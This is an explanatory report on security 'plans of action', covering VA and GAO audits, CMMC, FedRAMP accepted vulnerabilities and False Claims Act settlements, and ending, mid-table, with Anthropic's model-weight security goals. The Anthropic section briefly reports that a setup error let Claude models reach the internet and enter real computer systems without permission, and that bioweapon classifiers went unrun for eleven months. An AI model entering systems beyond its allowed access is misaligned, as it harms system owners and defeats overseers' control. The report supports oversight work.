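VA also left some completion dates unchanged after they had passed. In March 2025, the plan for one high-risk vulnerability had a completion date that had passed 15 months earlier. By July, three actions in the wider security program were also overdue, and VA had not given new dates for them.

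An authorizing official can see from an expired date that a repair is late, but not when it will be finished or whether anybody is still working on it. Without that information, the official can't judge whether to keep accepting the risk.

GAO noted that VA's inspector general had recommended in at least the two previous annual audits, for fiscal 2023 and 2024, that the department track and update its plans. VA had not carried out the recommendation by July 2025.

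### Repairs without proof

One agency in GAO's 2019 review had a formal process for checking repairs before closing them, but after using it to validate a repair, the agency still lacked sufficient evidence that it had corrected the deficiencies. If a closure procedure doesn't require a test result, the person who approves the closure can follow every step and still learn very little about whether the repair worked.

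VA had a similar problem. For fiscal 2024, its auditors recommended making sure that officials closed entries only with evidence showing "sufficient remediation of the identified weakness". The auditors closed this recommendation a year later because they hadn't seen the problem again.

The evidence of VA's progress on the MITRE findings also comes from VA's own reports. GAO reviewed data from the department's tracking system, interviewed officials, and judged the figures reliable enough for its purposes. This is weaker evidence than retesting the systems would provide, so GAO's report supports the claim that VA recorded 379 repairs more strongly than the claim that all 379 worked.

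GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Establish Risk Management Programs and Address Challenges* (2019) examined 23 civilian agencies and made 57 recommendations to them. One was that the Department of Agriculture should update its policies to require using risk assessments to prioritize its plans of action. Without ranking the plans by risk, the department might replace a missing visitor log before it fixed a flaw that exposed a whole network.

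In October 2021, Agriculture provided new policies and procedures that described how it would use risk assessments to rank its plans, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO had asked for a change of policy, so these documents were the right evidence, but they don't show that staff then repaired the most dangerous weaknesses first.

GAO made similar recommendations to two other departments and closed them on the same kind of evidence. The Department of Housing and Urban Development updated its procedures in March 2020, eight months after GAO's report. The Department of Commerce provided a revised handbook in February 2024, more than four and a half years after the report. An auditor would have to compare the order of repairs at all three departments before and after the change to learn whether the new policies had any effect.

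### Weaknesses that never reached a plan

As of March 2025, VA had neither fixed nor written a plan of action for seven of the high- or moderate-risk vulnerabilities that MITRE had reported more than a year earlier. By July, VA had fixed or written a plan for each of them. GAO was auditing the department at the time, which may have sped this up.

In the inspection published in February 2026, VA OIG also found that staff had not written required action plans. The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (CLA) found the same failure in its annual audit for fiscal 2025, published as VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). CLA tested 24 systems at 11 VA facilities and in VA's cloud, and found that staff had left certain known security deficiencies out of the plan-of-action process.

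An agency also can't write a plan for a weakness it hasn't discovered. CLA found that VA did not run comprehensive scans, which use passwords to look inside each machine, on all systems connected to its network. The department therefore had no complete list of its vulnerabilities. VA disagreed and said it met or exceeded all its thresholds for this kind of scan.

In fiscal 2018, 12 of the 16 agencies in GAO's sample had not fully accounted for their major systems or their hardware and software. MITRE raised a related concern at VA about "shadow IT", meaning systems that staff use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. VA had a program to manage shadow IT, but MITRE concluded that VA's existing processes couldn't deal with it.

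Automated monitoring should reduce the number of undiscovered weaknesses. The Department of Homeland Security's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program gives agencies tools to find devices on their networks and compare the devices' settings with federal standards. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) surveyed 23 civilian agencies about the program, and officials at 22 agreed that it had helped reduce their exposure to attack.

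However, 21 agencies had not fully installed the program's tools for network security and data protection, and several said they were waiting for guidance. Seven reported errors in the program's data that interfered with automatic reporting and led to manual corrections. Better tools can also make an agency's record look worse at first, because they find weaknesses that should already have been in a plan.

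### An improving record, and a dispute about it

VA reported that it cut the number of plans of action more than a year old by 93 percent during fiscal 2025. It moved many of its systems to a monitoring tool that collects evidence about controls almost in real time. VA said this helped it find gaps earlier and create and close plans faster.

VA OIG's audit provides some independent support. In it, CLA closed two earlier recommendations, one to keep plans of action for all known weaknesses and one to document repairs before closing a plan. CLA also reported that VA was getting better at fixing new vulnerabilities on network devices.

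The 93 percent reduction is hard to interpret without the original number of plans. It could be a fall from 1,000 old plans to 70, or from 14 to one. VA also didn't explain how the plans left the list. Staff might have made the systems safer by repairing the weaknesses, or they might have left the weaknesses in place and either formally accepted the risk or closed old entries and opened new ones for the same problem.

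CLA closed the recommendations because it did not see the "associated issues" in its fiscal 2025 assessment, which covered 24 systems. But GAO had found out-of-date plans earlier in 2025 among the five systems that MITRE tested, and CLA's own report still described deficiencies that were missing from plans. VA's record may have improved in most places and remained poor in others.

VA rejected all 19 of the audit's remaining recommendations. CLA had repeated 17 of them from the year before, some in modified form. The news site MeriTalk wrote in *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* that the department had "essentially failed" the audit. Paul Lawrence, VA's deputy secretary, replied that many of the recommended actions were already under way or complete. He also said the audit reflected a single point in time in a program that VA monitors continuously.

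CLA conceded that its scans can't determine how long a vulnerability has been on VA's network, but it had found flaws that had been public knowledge for a long time, including some that attackers had already exploited elsewhere. It suggested that VA might be removing vulnerabilities faster than it updated the standard software images it uses to set up new machines. If so, technicians could fix a flaw on every existing computer and then reintroduce it when they installed a new one.

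VA and CLA also disagreed about whether a plan of action reduces risk by itself. VA listed its plans, along with logging and tools that detect intruders, among the measures that protected systems it couldn't immediately repair. CLA replied that it "did not always find that these items directly mitigate the risk". CLA is right on this point, because a plan may lead somebody to block an attack later but gives the machine no protection until then.

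The dispute matters for provisional credit because VA was also giving its systems longer authorizations. The share authorized to operate for two years or more rose from 46.7 percent to 63.9 percent in fiscal 2025. VA took this as evidence that its controls were working over time. But CLA found that the department's independent assessors could examine only a small portion of the systems up for authorization each year. For fiscal 2026, VA aimed to have every reportable system seeking authorization independently assessed.

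### What the counts leave out

The most detailed findings come from systems that auditors had special reasons to examine. Congress ordered the MITRE assessment, and MITRE chose systems essential to VA's operations. VA then had to send its repair plan to two congressional committees. That attention may have led VA to work faster than it would have on an ordinary system. But these systems may also have been unusually complicated and therefore slower to repair.

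An agency can also report fewer overdue plans by recording fewer weaknesses. Suppose one agency finds 200 weaknesses, writes a plan for each and is late on 30. Another has the same 200 weaknesses but writes plans for only 40 and is late on four. The second agency reports fewer overdue plans and a lower late rate, 10 percent instead of 15, but it has no plans to fix the other 160 weaknesses. To compare the two, an auditor has to check for weaknesses without plans before counting overdue plans.

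Changes in what an agency includes can have the same effect on its ratings. DHS's score for the Identify function rose from Level 1 in fiscal 2019 to Level 4 in fiscal 2020. The department's inspector general explained that the 2020 ratings left out the Coast Guard, which had started sending its security reports to the Pentagon. GAO noted that the ratings improved because they no longer reflected the Coast Guard's reporting problems.

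In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that defense contractors applied safeguards inconsistently. That finding doesn't show how many repair deadlines the contractors had missed, because generally nobody in government had to track their plans of action.

Late plans are also hard to connect to actual harm. CLA warned that VA's unpatched systems could let attackers reach essential data, which is a reasonable judgment about risk but not evidence that it happened. GAO sorted the 31,107 security incidents that federal agencies reported in fiscal 2018 by method of attack, which doesn't show how many attackers used a weakness already in a plan. To find out, investigators would have to check the plan after each breach and record whether the weakness was there, with what date, and for how long.

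Reported incidents fell from 77,183 in fiscal 2015 to 35,277 in fiscal 2017, partly because agencies no longer had to report attempted access, scans and incidents that didn't involve computers. The drop therefore doesn't show that agencies had become better at repairing weaknesses.

### Why repairs run late

VA officials gave GAO several reasons for missed dates, including a lack of money and staff. The department estimated in 2024 that dealing with MITRE's findings would cost $60.8 million. OMB's form asks for the cost and source of funds for each repair, so an agency writing a plan should be able to see which repairs lack funding and therefore have no reliable completion date.

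Staff shortages affected record-keeping as well as repairs. VA officials said that staff cuts had led the department to combine roles and reorganize responsibilities, which made it harder to document plans. All 23 agencies in GAO's 2019 review of risk management reported difficulty hiring and keeping cybersecurity managers. Nineteen had trouble balancing security against daily operations, for instance when a repair would require shutting down a system people needed.

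Old equipment is a third cause. CLA found that many of VA's older systems had been obsolete for several years and that their suppliers no longer supported them. Without new patches, VA has to replace these systems or protect them in some other way, and a hospital can't always take a medical device out of service while it waits for a new one. VA officials also cited a system migration as a reason for delay. Moving to a new system may be the best permanent repair, but then the date for fixing a small flaw depends on a much larger project.

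Some weaknesses have no clear owner. At some VA medical centers and data centers, CLA found that several parts of the department sharing a network had not clearly settled who owned certain devices. Some of the devices outside the technology office's control had significant vulnerabilities. OMB's form requires an owner for each entry, but an agency can't name one until someone accepts responsibility.

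Auditors have said less about how agencies choose their dates, but the VA record suggests that some dates are little better than guesses. The department gave Congress a single date for all 107 findings in System 1, although they ranged from low to high risk and presumably needed different amounts of work. Some of its program work was also late because it was still "awaiting decisions on alternatives", and an agency that hasn't decided how to fix something has little basis for saying when it will finish.

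The agencies' record also reflects how little outside pressure they face. OMB reviewed agencies' security in meetings called CyberStat, but it reduced the number of agencies involved from 24 in fiscal 2016 to three in fiscal 2018. GAO found that this reduction restricted oversight, and it recommended expanding the meetings. GAO can recommend fixes but can't order them. As of January 2022, agencies had not carried out about 880 of the roughly 3,800 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

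Binding orders have had more success. Under a 2016 directive, agencies reported progress in securing or replacing vulnerable network equipment, according to a 2020 GAO review. Agencies didn't always meet the deadlines in such directives, but they couldn't set later ones for themselves, which an ordinary plan of action allows.

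## What happens when a plan is not kept

A defense contractor that misses CMMC's 180-day limit automatically loses its conditional status. A cloud provider that needs more than 192 days to deal with a vulnerability must label it "accepted" and can keep its FedRAMP certification. A contractor that bills the government knowing it hasn't met its security requirements may have to repay the money plus a penalty, though usually years later and only if an employee reports it. Federal agencies face no comparable penalty for late plans.

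### When a conditional status lapses

A contractor whose conditional status expires has to start again with a new assessment, as it would after a failed closeout, according to the U.S. Department of War. Until it finishes that assessment, it can't win a contract that requires the status. In the earlier example, the contractor lost its status on July 28, 23 days before its log server was working. Losing the status could be very expensive if the department awards a contract in August that the contractor wants. If the next such contract is due in November, the contractor loses little more than the cost of assessing itself again.

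The effect on current contracts is less certain. The Department of Defense's 2024 program rule provides for "standard contractual remedies" if a conditional status expires during a contract. These range from a demand to correct the problem to termination. A contracting officer who needs the contractor's parts may not want to terminate over a server due in three weeks. A firm with one long contract therefore has less reason to finish on time than a firm that bids often.

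The rule also gives no credit for partial progress. A contractor that closes 21 of its 22 gaps loses its status, just like one that closes none. This gives the contractor a strong reason to finish the last repair while it can still meet the deadline. But if it learns in May that its server can't arrive by July, it no longer has any reason to finish the other 21 repairs by July 28, though it will still need them for its next assessment.

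The department's explanation doesn't rule out a second conditional status. If the new assessment can lead to one, the contractor could assess itself on July 29 with the server still not working and have until January 25, 2028, to close the same gap. An outside assessor would charge for a full assessment each time, which would discourage this. But while the Pentagon's suspension of required outside assessments lasts, many contractors can repeat the process with some staff time and another signed affirmation. The gap could then stay open for more than 180 days, because the limit would apply to each plan separately.

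### Revoking a cloud service's certification

FedRAMP has threatened to revoke the certifications of providers that haven't adopted its new vulnerability rules by March 7, 2027. In its notice, the program said the monthly scans most existing services rely on are "insufficient" to give agencies the assurance that CISA's directive requires.

During the grace period for a provider under a corrective action plan, all agencies receive a notice, and FedRAMP may require the provider to submit extra information, different reports or reports on a different schedule. Formal action under the plan also overrides the usual rule on withholding details that would help an attacker. A contractor with a conditional status is not subject to this scrutiny during its 180 days.

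Revocation would affect every agency that uses the service. It could also affect defense contractors, which are allowed to store sensitive information only with cloud providers that meet FedRAMP's Moderate security baseline or its equivalent. This makes revocation a serious threat but hard to carry out, because some customers would have no replacement ready. A provider with many federal customers might reasonably guess that FedRAMP would hesitate to revoke its authorization.

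There is some evidence that FedRAMP intends to enforce the deadline. When FedRAMP brought it forward, it said that CISA would not accept "slow incremental adoption" of the new methods. But nobody will know until March 2027 whether FedRAMP enforces the deadline.

The threat is also limited. A provider can adopt the rules on time, report every month as required, and still leave a particular vulnerability unfixed, though it must then call the vulnerability accepted.

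### Accepted vulnerabilities

FedRAMP's 2026 rules require a provider to categorize a vulnerability as accepted if the provider has not fully mitigated or remediated it within 192 days of evaluating it, or won't do so. This applies even if the provider still intends to make the repair.

The label changes what the provider has to include in its monthly reports.

| Information | Required for other vulnerabilities | Required for accepted vulnerabilities |
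|---|---|---|
| When and how the provider found it, and when it finished the evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| Whether an attack is likely, and possible from the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Current rating, N1 to N5 | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier ratings, and the date of each reduction | Yes | No |
| Expected date of the next reduction | Yes | No |
| Whether the repair is overdue or likely to be | Yes | No |
| Final outcome | Yes | No |
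| Why the provider has accepted it | No | Yes |

In the log-server example, the cloud provider evaluated the vulnerability on January 15, 2027, so its 192 days end on July 26. Suppose it makes nightly copies of the logs, which lower the rating to N2, and does nothing else until the new server is ready. If the lower rating restarts the clock, the provider's next deadline is June 2.

In May the supplier warns that the server won't be working until August 20. The provider now knows it will miss July 26, so on a literal reading it must label the vulnerability accepted right away. The provider is late once June 2 passes, but it never has to report the repair as overdue or mention August 20 in its reports.

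### Why agencies hold the plans

FedRAMP advises agencies to keep their own plans of action where their policies call for it, including when an agency takes its own steps to reduce a risk. That example suggests why FedRAMP assigned the plans to agencies. Once a provider has accepted a vulnerability, its customers can't count on a repair, so they have to provide any dependable protection themselves. An agency could keep its own copy of the activity logs, move its most sensitive records elsewhere, or switch to another service. Those tasks have owners and dates within the agency, so they fit in a plan of action.

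The agency's plan doesn't oblige the provider to do anything. If 30 agencies use the service, each may write an entry about the same logs, but none can order the server. Under the older rules, the provider kept one plan that all its agency customers could read. An agency may also decide that its policies don't require an entry. If every agency decides this, nobody has a dated plan for dealing with the weakness.

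### The dispute over the label

The best argument for the accepted label is that it is honest. Under FedRAMP's rule, a cloud provider couldn't leave an entry with a long-expired date, the way Veterans Affairs did. After 192 days at the latest, it would have to tell customers that it had accepted the vulnerability, and why. That information is more useful than an expired date to a customer deciding whether to store medical records in the service.

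FedRAMP advises providers in its two most demanding classes to treat vulnerabilities rated N4 or N5 as reportable incidents if attackers are likely to exploit them and can reach them from the internet. The advice applies until the provider has reduced the danger, and it makes no exception for vulnerabilities labeled as accepted.

However, the "accepted" label ends a provider's commitment to fix a vulnerability even though the provider has not fixed it. A provider that is three weeks from finishing a repair gets the same label as one that will never start. With no limit on the number or severity of accepted vulnerabilities, a provider could win customers with a list of planned repairs and later accept most of the vulnerabilities instead of fixing them.

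Customers may not notice, either. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review an accepted vulnerability only when the provider adds it to the list, or when a change in the agency's own use leads to a new risk assessment. An agency that follows this advice will look once, perhaps when the provider's explanation is most reassuring, and will have no prompt to look again if the repair stalls.

The "accepted vulnerability" label is more honest than a stale date, but FedRAMP could have kept a date as well. It could require providers to report when they expect to finish fixing an accepted vulnerability, or to state that they don't expect to. Providers may already volunteer this as supplementary information, but those with the worst answers have the least reason to do so.

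Of the possible outcomes, acceptance gives the provider the least reason to finish the work. The provider faces no consequence unless a customer objects, and a customer that depends on the service may object without leaving. A provider might still hurry to finish before day 192 to avoid having to explain itself, but there is no record yet of whether providers do this, because the rules become mandatory only in December 2026.

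### Liability under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to stop contractors from defrauding the government. The act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable to repay the money plus damages. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor can't avoid liability by refusing to check whether its claims are true.

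In cybersecurity cases, the Justice Department argues that a contractor's invoice is false if the contractor knew it wasn't meeting the contract's security requirements, even if it delivered the goods. One of those requirements, in SP 800-171, is to develop and implement plans of action. A contractor that abandons its plan may therefore have broken that requirement as well as leaving the original gap open.

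The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Many of these whistleblowers are employees, who can see things that contracting officers can't.

### The ILC Dover settlement

On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace companies, would pay $13 million to settle claims over their work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The department alleged that the companies had billed the agencies between 2018 and 2024 while knowing they hadn't met their security requirements, as Starks reported in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026). The companies did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

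The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) lists the dates that the settlement agreement gives for each kind of failure. ILC allegedly failed to develop and implement plans of action from January 2018 to May 2019, and again from January 2022 to September 2024. The two periods cover about four of the nearly seven years in dispute. The agreement doesn't explain the dates, and Crowell & Moring warned against assuming that ILC had complied between them.

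Consultants hired by ILC allegedly told it in November 2018 that dozens of controls were missing, and consultants allegedly told it much the same in September 2024. According to Legal 500, the government calculated that the companies' score would have been minus 59 in 2018 and 21 in 2024. Neither score was official, because ILC allegedly lacked the security plans needed to produce one. Both are far below the 88 that CMMC now requires for conditional status.

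The other allegations concerned missing security plans, missing or defective self-assessments, and a cloud provider whose security ILC hadn't checked. The government did not identify any cyberattack or stolen data.

ILC Dover's current owner, Ingersoll Rand, said that it learned of the problem after buying the company in June 2024 and that ILC Dover complied with the requirements by October. If so, the company finished in about four months what it had allegedly left undone for more than six years. The settlement can't have caused this, since it came two years later. A new owner with money and a reason to act may have mattered more, although the prospect of a lawsuit could have been part of that reason.

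Half of the $13 million is restitution for the government's loss, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). ILC therefore paid twice the loss. Philip Root, its former director of cybersecurity, brought the case and receives $2.35 million. He also claimed that ILC fired him for raising concerns, and the company appears to have settled that claim for another $180,000.

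Root had also sued others, including a firm that had worked for ILC and was accredited to carry out CMMC assessments. The Justice Department took up only the case against ILC, and the claims against the others have since been dropped.

### Earlier cases about plans and scores

Penn State University's settlement in October 2024 is closer to a simple case of a plan not kept. The university had told the Pentagon that some of its controls were missing. According to *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims*, an article on StateCollege.com, the government alleged that the university misrepresented when it would put the missing controls in place and did not pursue its plan to do so. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania said the allegations covered 15 contracts and subcontracts between 2018 and 2023. Penn State paid $1.25 million and said the settlement was not an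 admission of wrongdoing.

If the allegations were true, Penn State disclosed its security gaps but misrepresented when it would fix them. The case suggests that a completion date on a plan can be a false statement to the government.

The Penn State agreement did not mention restitution. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) suggested that, without a breach, the government may have found it hard to prove a loss. The ILC settlement weakens that explanation, because it included $6.5 million in restitution even though no breach was alleged.

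A case against MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, centered on a false score. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it the true score was minus 142. MORSECORP corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million and, unlike ILC and Penn State, admitted the facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

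The law firm Steptoe's *Paper Trail Liability* (2026) counts at least six settlements since October 2024 in which a missing or deficient security plan or plan of action was a central allegation. The latest was a $5 million settlement with Johnson Controls, which supplied heating and cooling equipment to several departments. The company allegedly failed to fully carry out its plans.

### Whether liability gets the work done

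Settlements are large, but a contractor has to weigh them against the chance of having to pay one. Suppose a firm would have to spend $400,000 to finish its controls, and a settlement would cost it $5 million. If it cared only about money, it would finish the controls if it put the chance of a settlement above 8 percent.

The actual chance is probably much lower. In early November 2026, Arnold & Porter counted 17 settlements since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021. Ten of them concerned the Pentagon's rule on SP 800-171, which covers tens of thousands of contractors. Nobody knows how many contractors have broken the rule, but even if only 1,000 had, ten settlements would mean a 1 percent chance. Legal fees and damage to a firm's reputation would raise the cost of a settlement, but not enough to close that gap.

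Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases, and they typically had some responsibility for security or information technology. The person who maintains a plan of action knows best whether anybody is following it, and Root's share shows how much that person can earn as a whistleblower. A firm that ignores its security director therefore runs a higher risk than the average suggests, while a five-person company whose owner keeps the plan runs a much lower one.

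Liability also depends more on falsehood than on lateness. If a contractor misses a date but corrects its records and tells the government, prosecutors have little basis for a case. The act therefore gives contractors a stronger reason to be truthful about a late repair than to finish it.

Written records increase the threat to a firm. Crowell & Moring pointed out that an assessment listing missing controls can become evidence that the contractor knew about them. A plan that the contractor wrote and then ignored can too, which makes a plan a more serious commitment than it looks. The risk might also tempt a firm to hire fewer consultants or write vaguer plans. That would be a poor defense, but a firm with no experience of prosecutors may not know that the government also treated the lack of plans at ILC as a violation.

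## What AI developers have promised about security upgrades

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes dated goals for protecting its model weights, but it doesn't treat them as binding and it grades its own progress. By September 30, 2026, it had finished the first stage of two experimental security projects, one four and a half months after the original date. Its broadest security goal is due on July 1, 2027, and if it misses that date, its only stated obligation is to report the failure.

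Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023 and that 11 other companies had followed by March 2026. They also wrote that no other leading developer explained its decisions to go ahead with a model in as structured a way as Anthropic did. Anthropic also archives its old goals with their original dates, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it later reported.

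### Why model weights need protection

A developer that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block dangerous answers and close accounts. It can do none of this if a thief copies the weights and runs the model on other machines. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gave this as the main reason for guarding the weights. The company was most worried about people who want help making biological or chemical weapons. Such help takes many exchanges over a long time, and a stolen copy would answer as many questions as they liked.

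An agency that installs a missing screen lock in July is safe from then on. But if somebody copies an AI developer's model weights before the developer closes a security gap, closing it later won't get the copy back.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organization RAND proposed a five-level scale for this kind of security, with each higher level corresponding to a more capable attacker. They identified 38 ways to attack model weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a co-author's company.

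| Level | Attacker that the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | States with strong cyber forces, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for the highest level, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

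Model weights are easy to locate. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers increasingly confine them to data centers, though they still sometimes keep them on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The methods for building a model are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a person can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

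### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied security to what a model could do. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's similarly named levels. Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 consisted of a standard for preventing misuse of the model and a security standard, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

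Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until adequate safeguards were in place. On its face, this commitment did not allow a plan of action to substitute for finished controls.

In October 2024 the company described 17 groups of security controls that it planned for ASL-3, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website. It called the descriptions non-binding and gave no dates. In May 2025 it reported more than 100 new controls, and many of them matched the plan:

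- **Approved software.** Anthropic had planned to let only trusted programs run on employees' devices, and it reported that it had installed this restriction.
- **Access to weights.** It had planned to grant access only temporarily. Employees now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically.
- **Decoys.** It had planned to set traps for intruders, including fake model weights. It reported using decoys but didn't mention fake weights.

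The 2025 report didn't mention two other planned items, an executive risk council and regular sweeps of offices for hidden surveillance devices. Anthropic said its list was incomplete, so it may have done both.

Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security. It reported 5.2 percent, narrowly meeting the target, and that figure included "security-adjacent" jobs, which outsiders can't count.

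### The change of scope in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. On May 14, it made what it called a minor revision, which narrowed the list of attackers the standard had to stop. The revised footnote excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

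The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard earlier seemed to cover an engineer with that access whom a criminal gang bribes to steal the weights, but the new wording excludes that engineer. On a broad reading, it also excludes employees of the cloud companies that run the machines.

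Anthropic still built defenses against such people. One rule requires a second person to approve access to weights, which also makes a single stolen account less useful to an outsider. But Anthropic no longer had to show that these defenses would be enough.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's controls would have satisfied the earlier wording. A federal agency whose controls fell short would record the gap in its plan of action. Anthropic changed the requirement, so it had no gap to record. Outsiders know about the change because Anthropic published it and kept the old version available.

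### What remained unfinished at the launch

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It admitted that the first version of these protections would "almost certainly not be perfect".

One unfinished control was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large, so a low limit makes theft slow. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and an intruder can send out only ten gigabytes an hour without setting off an alarm. Copying everything would take 200 hours, giving security staff more than eight days to notice. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult, but it gave no date for that.

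Anthropic also planned to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and to track whether staff resolved them on time. Most large organizations have such exceptions. The public could tell that some work remained, but Anthropic didn't publish how many exceptions there were, how serious they were or when they were due to be resolved. It may have had something like a plan of action internally, since it had a process for handling audit findings and drew partly on NIST's SP 800-53, which calls for such a plan.

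### What later reports added

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long and covers model weight security in an appendix of about two pages.

The second report, in August, disclosed a serious gap in the other half of ASL-3. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

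The lapse began when Anthropic activated ASL-3. It was unrelated to stolen weights, but the company relied largely on its own checks for both halves of the standard. For eleven months it had a missing control and no record of it, much like the weaknesses at Veterans Affairs that never reached a plan. Anthropic's disclosure shows some willingness to report bad news, but also how long a gap can last when the responsible organization doesn't know about it.

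Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model does serious harm in a high-stakes setting, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Three of the incidents began with a setup error at an outside company testing Claude models. The error let the models reach the internet and enter real computer systems without permission, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nobody is known to have stolen weights in these incidents, but they show that an environment can have an unintended internet connection. According to rud.is, concerns about cyberattacks also led to changes in the August report's appendix on weight security.

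### From a condition to a goal

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned the next step, security at roughly RAND's SL4, into a recommendation for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes Anthropic's own dated goals as "not hard commitments".

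Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to improve its security while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous capability, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The case for provisional credit is similar, since CMMC 1.0 gave contractors a reason to hide their gaps.

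The old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

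In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi called Anthropic's new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objected that nothing in it stops the company from releasing a model before the safeguards are ready.

He was using the phrase in its everyday sense, but Anthropic's commitments can still be compared with formal plans of action. Like CMMC, Anthropic has kept a minimum, because it promises to maintain ASL-3. Above that minimum, it is closer to a defense contractor in 2017, whose plan nobody in government had to check.

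### The current security goals

Anthropic's goals with target dates are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last revised on October 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The table includes the security goals in force on that date and the promises in the main policy that affect the security of model weights.

| Promise | Date or trigger | Evidence of completion | If Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | As long as its models can significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Regular risk reports | It must report noteworthy changes |
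| Move toward "eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | January 1, 2027 | Its own update | It must report the failure |
| "Leveling up across the board": complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Its own update | It must report the failure |
| Reach roughly SL4 | No date. Recommended to all developers once AI can automate top-level research or replace scarce weapons experts | A "strong argument" that the models are safe | Nothing, unless its conditional commitments apply |

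The conditional commitments in the last row depend on what competitors do. Anthropic would follow its own recommendations if it were confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the policy as a whole, and has to oversee its implementation and make sure it has enough resources. But Anthropic names no individual or team as the owner of the goals it has archived in full, although OMB's form requires an owner to be named.

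Anthropic aims for a "strong majority" of the improvements, which allows it to leave some undone. Unlike CMMC's rule, its short statement of the goal doesn't specify which ones it must finish, although the company writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link".

Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and its policy recommends that developers have roughly SL4 security by that point. But its goal of leveling up its security isn't due until July 2027, and Anthropic leaves it out when it lists what it expects to have accomplished by early 2027. If the forecast is right, Anthropic could have the more dangerous models before it finishes its planned security improvements. It has published no date for reaching SL4.

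Anthropic expanded this goal in October to include the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying computing platform, because it was building more data centers of its own. It did not change the July date.

### One goal in the form of a plan of action

The best-documented security goal concerns isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the internet. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to begin one to three ambitious security projects by April 1. One of the two it chose was to build a small prototype to learn how its work would change under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. The table describes that project in the eight columns of OMB's form, using Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) and the roadmap's log of changes.

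| Column | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
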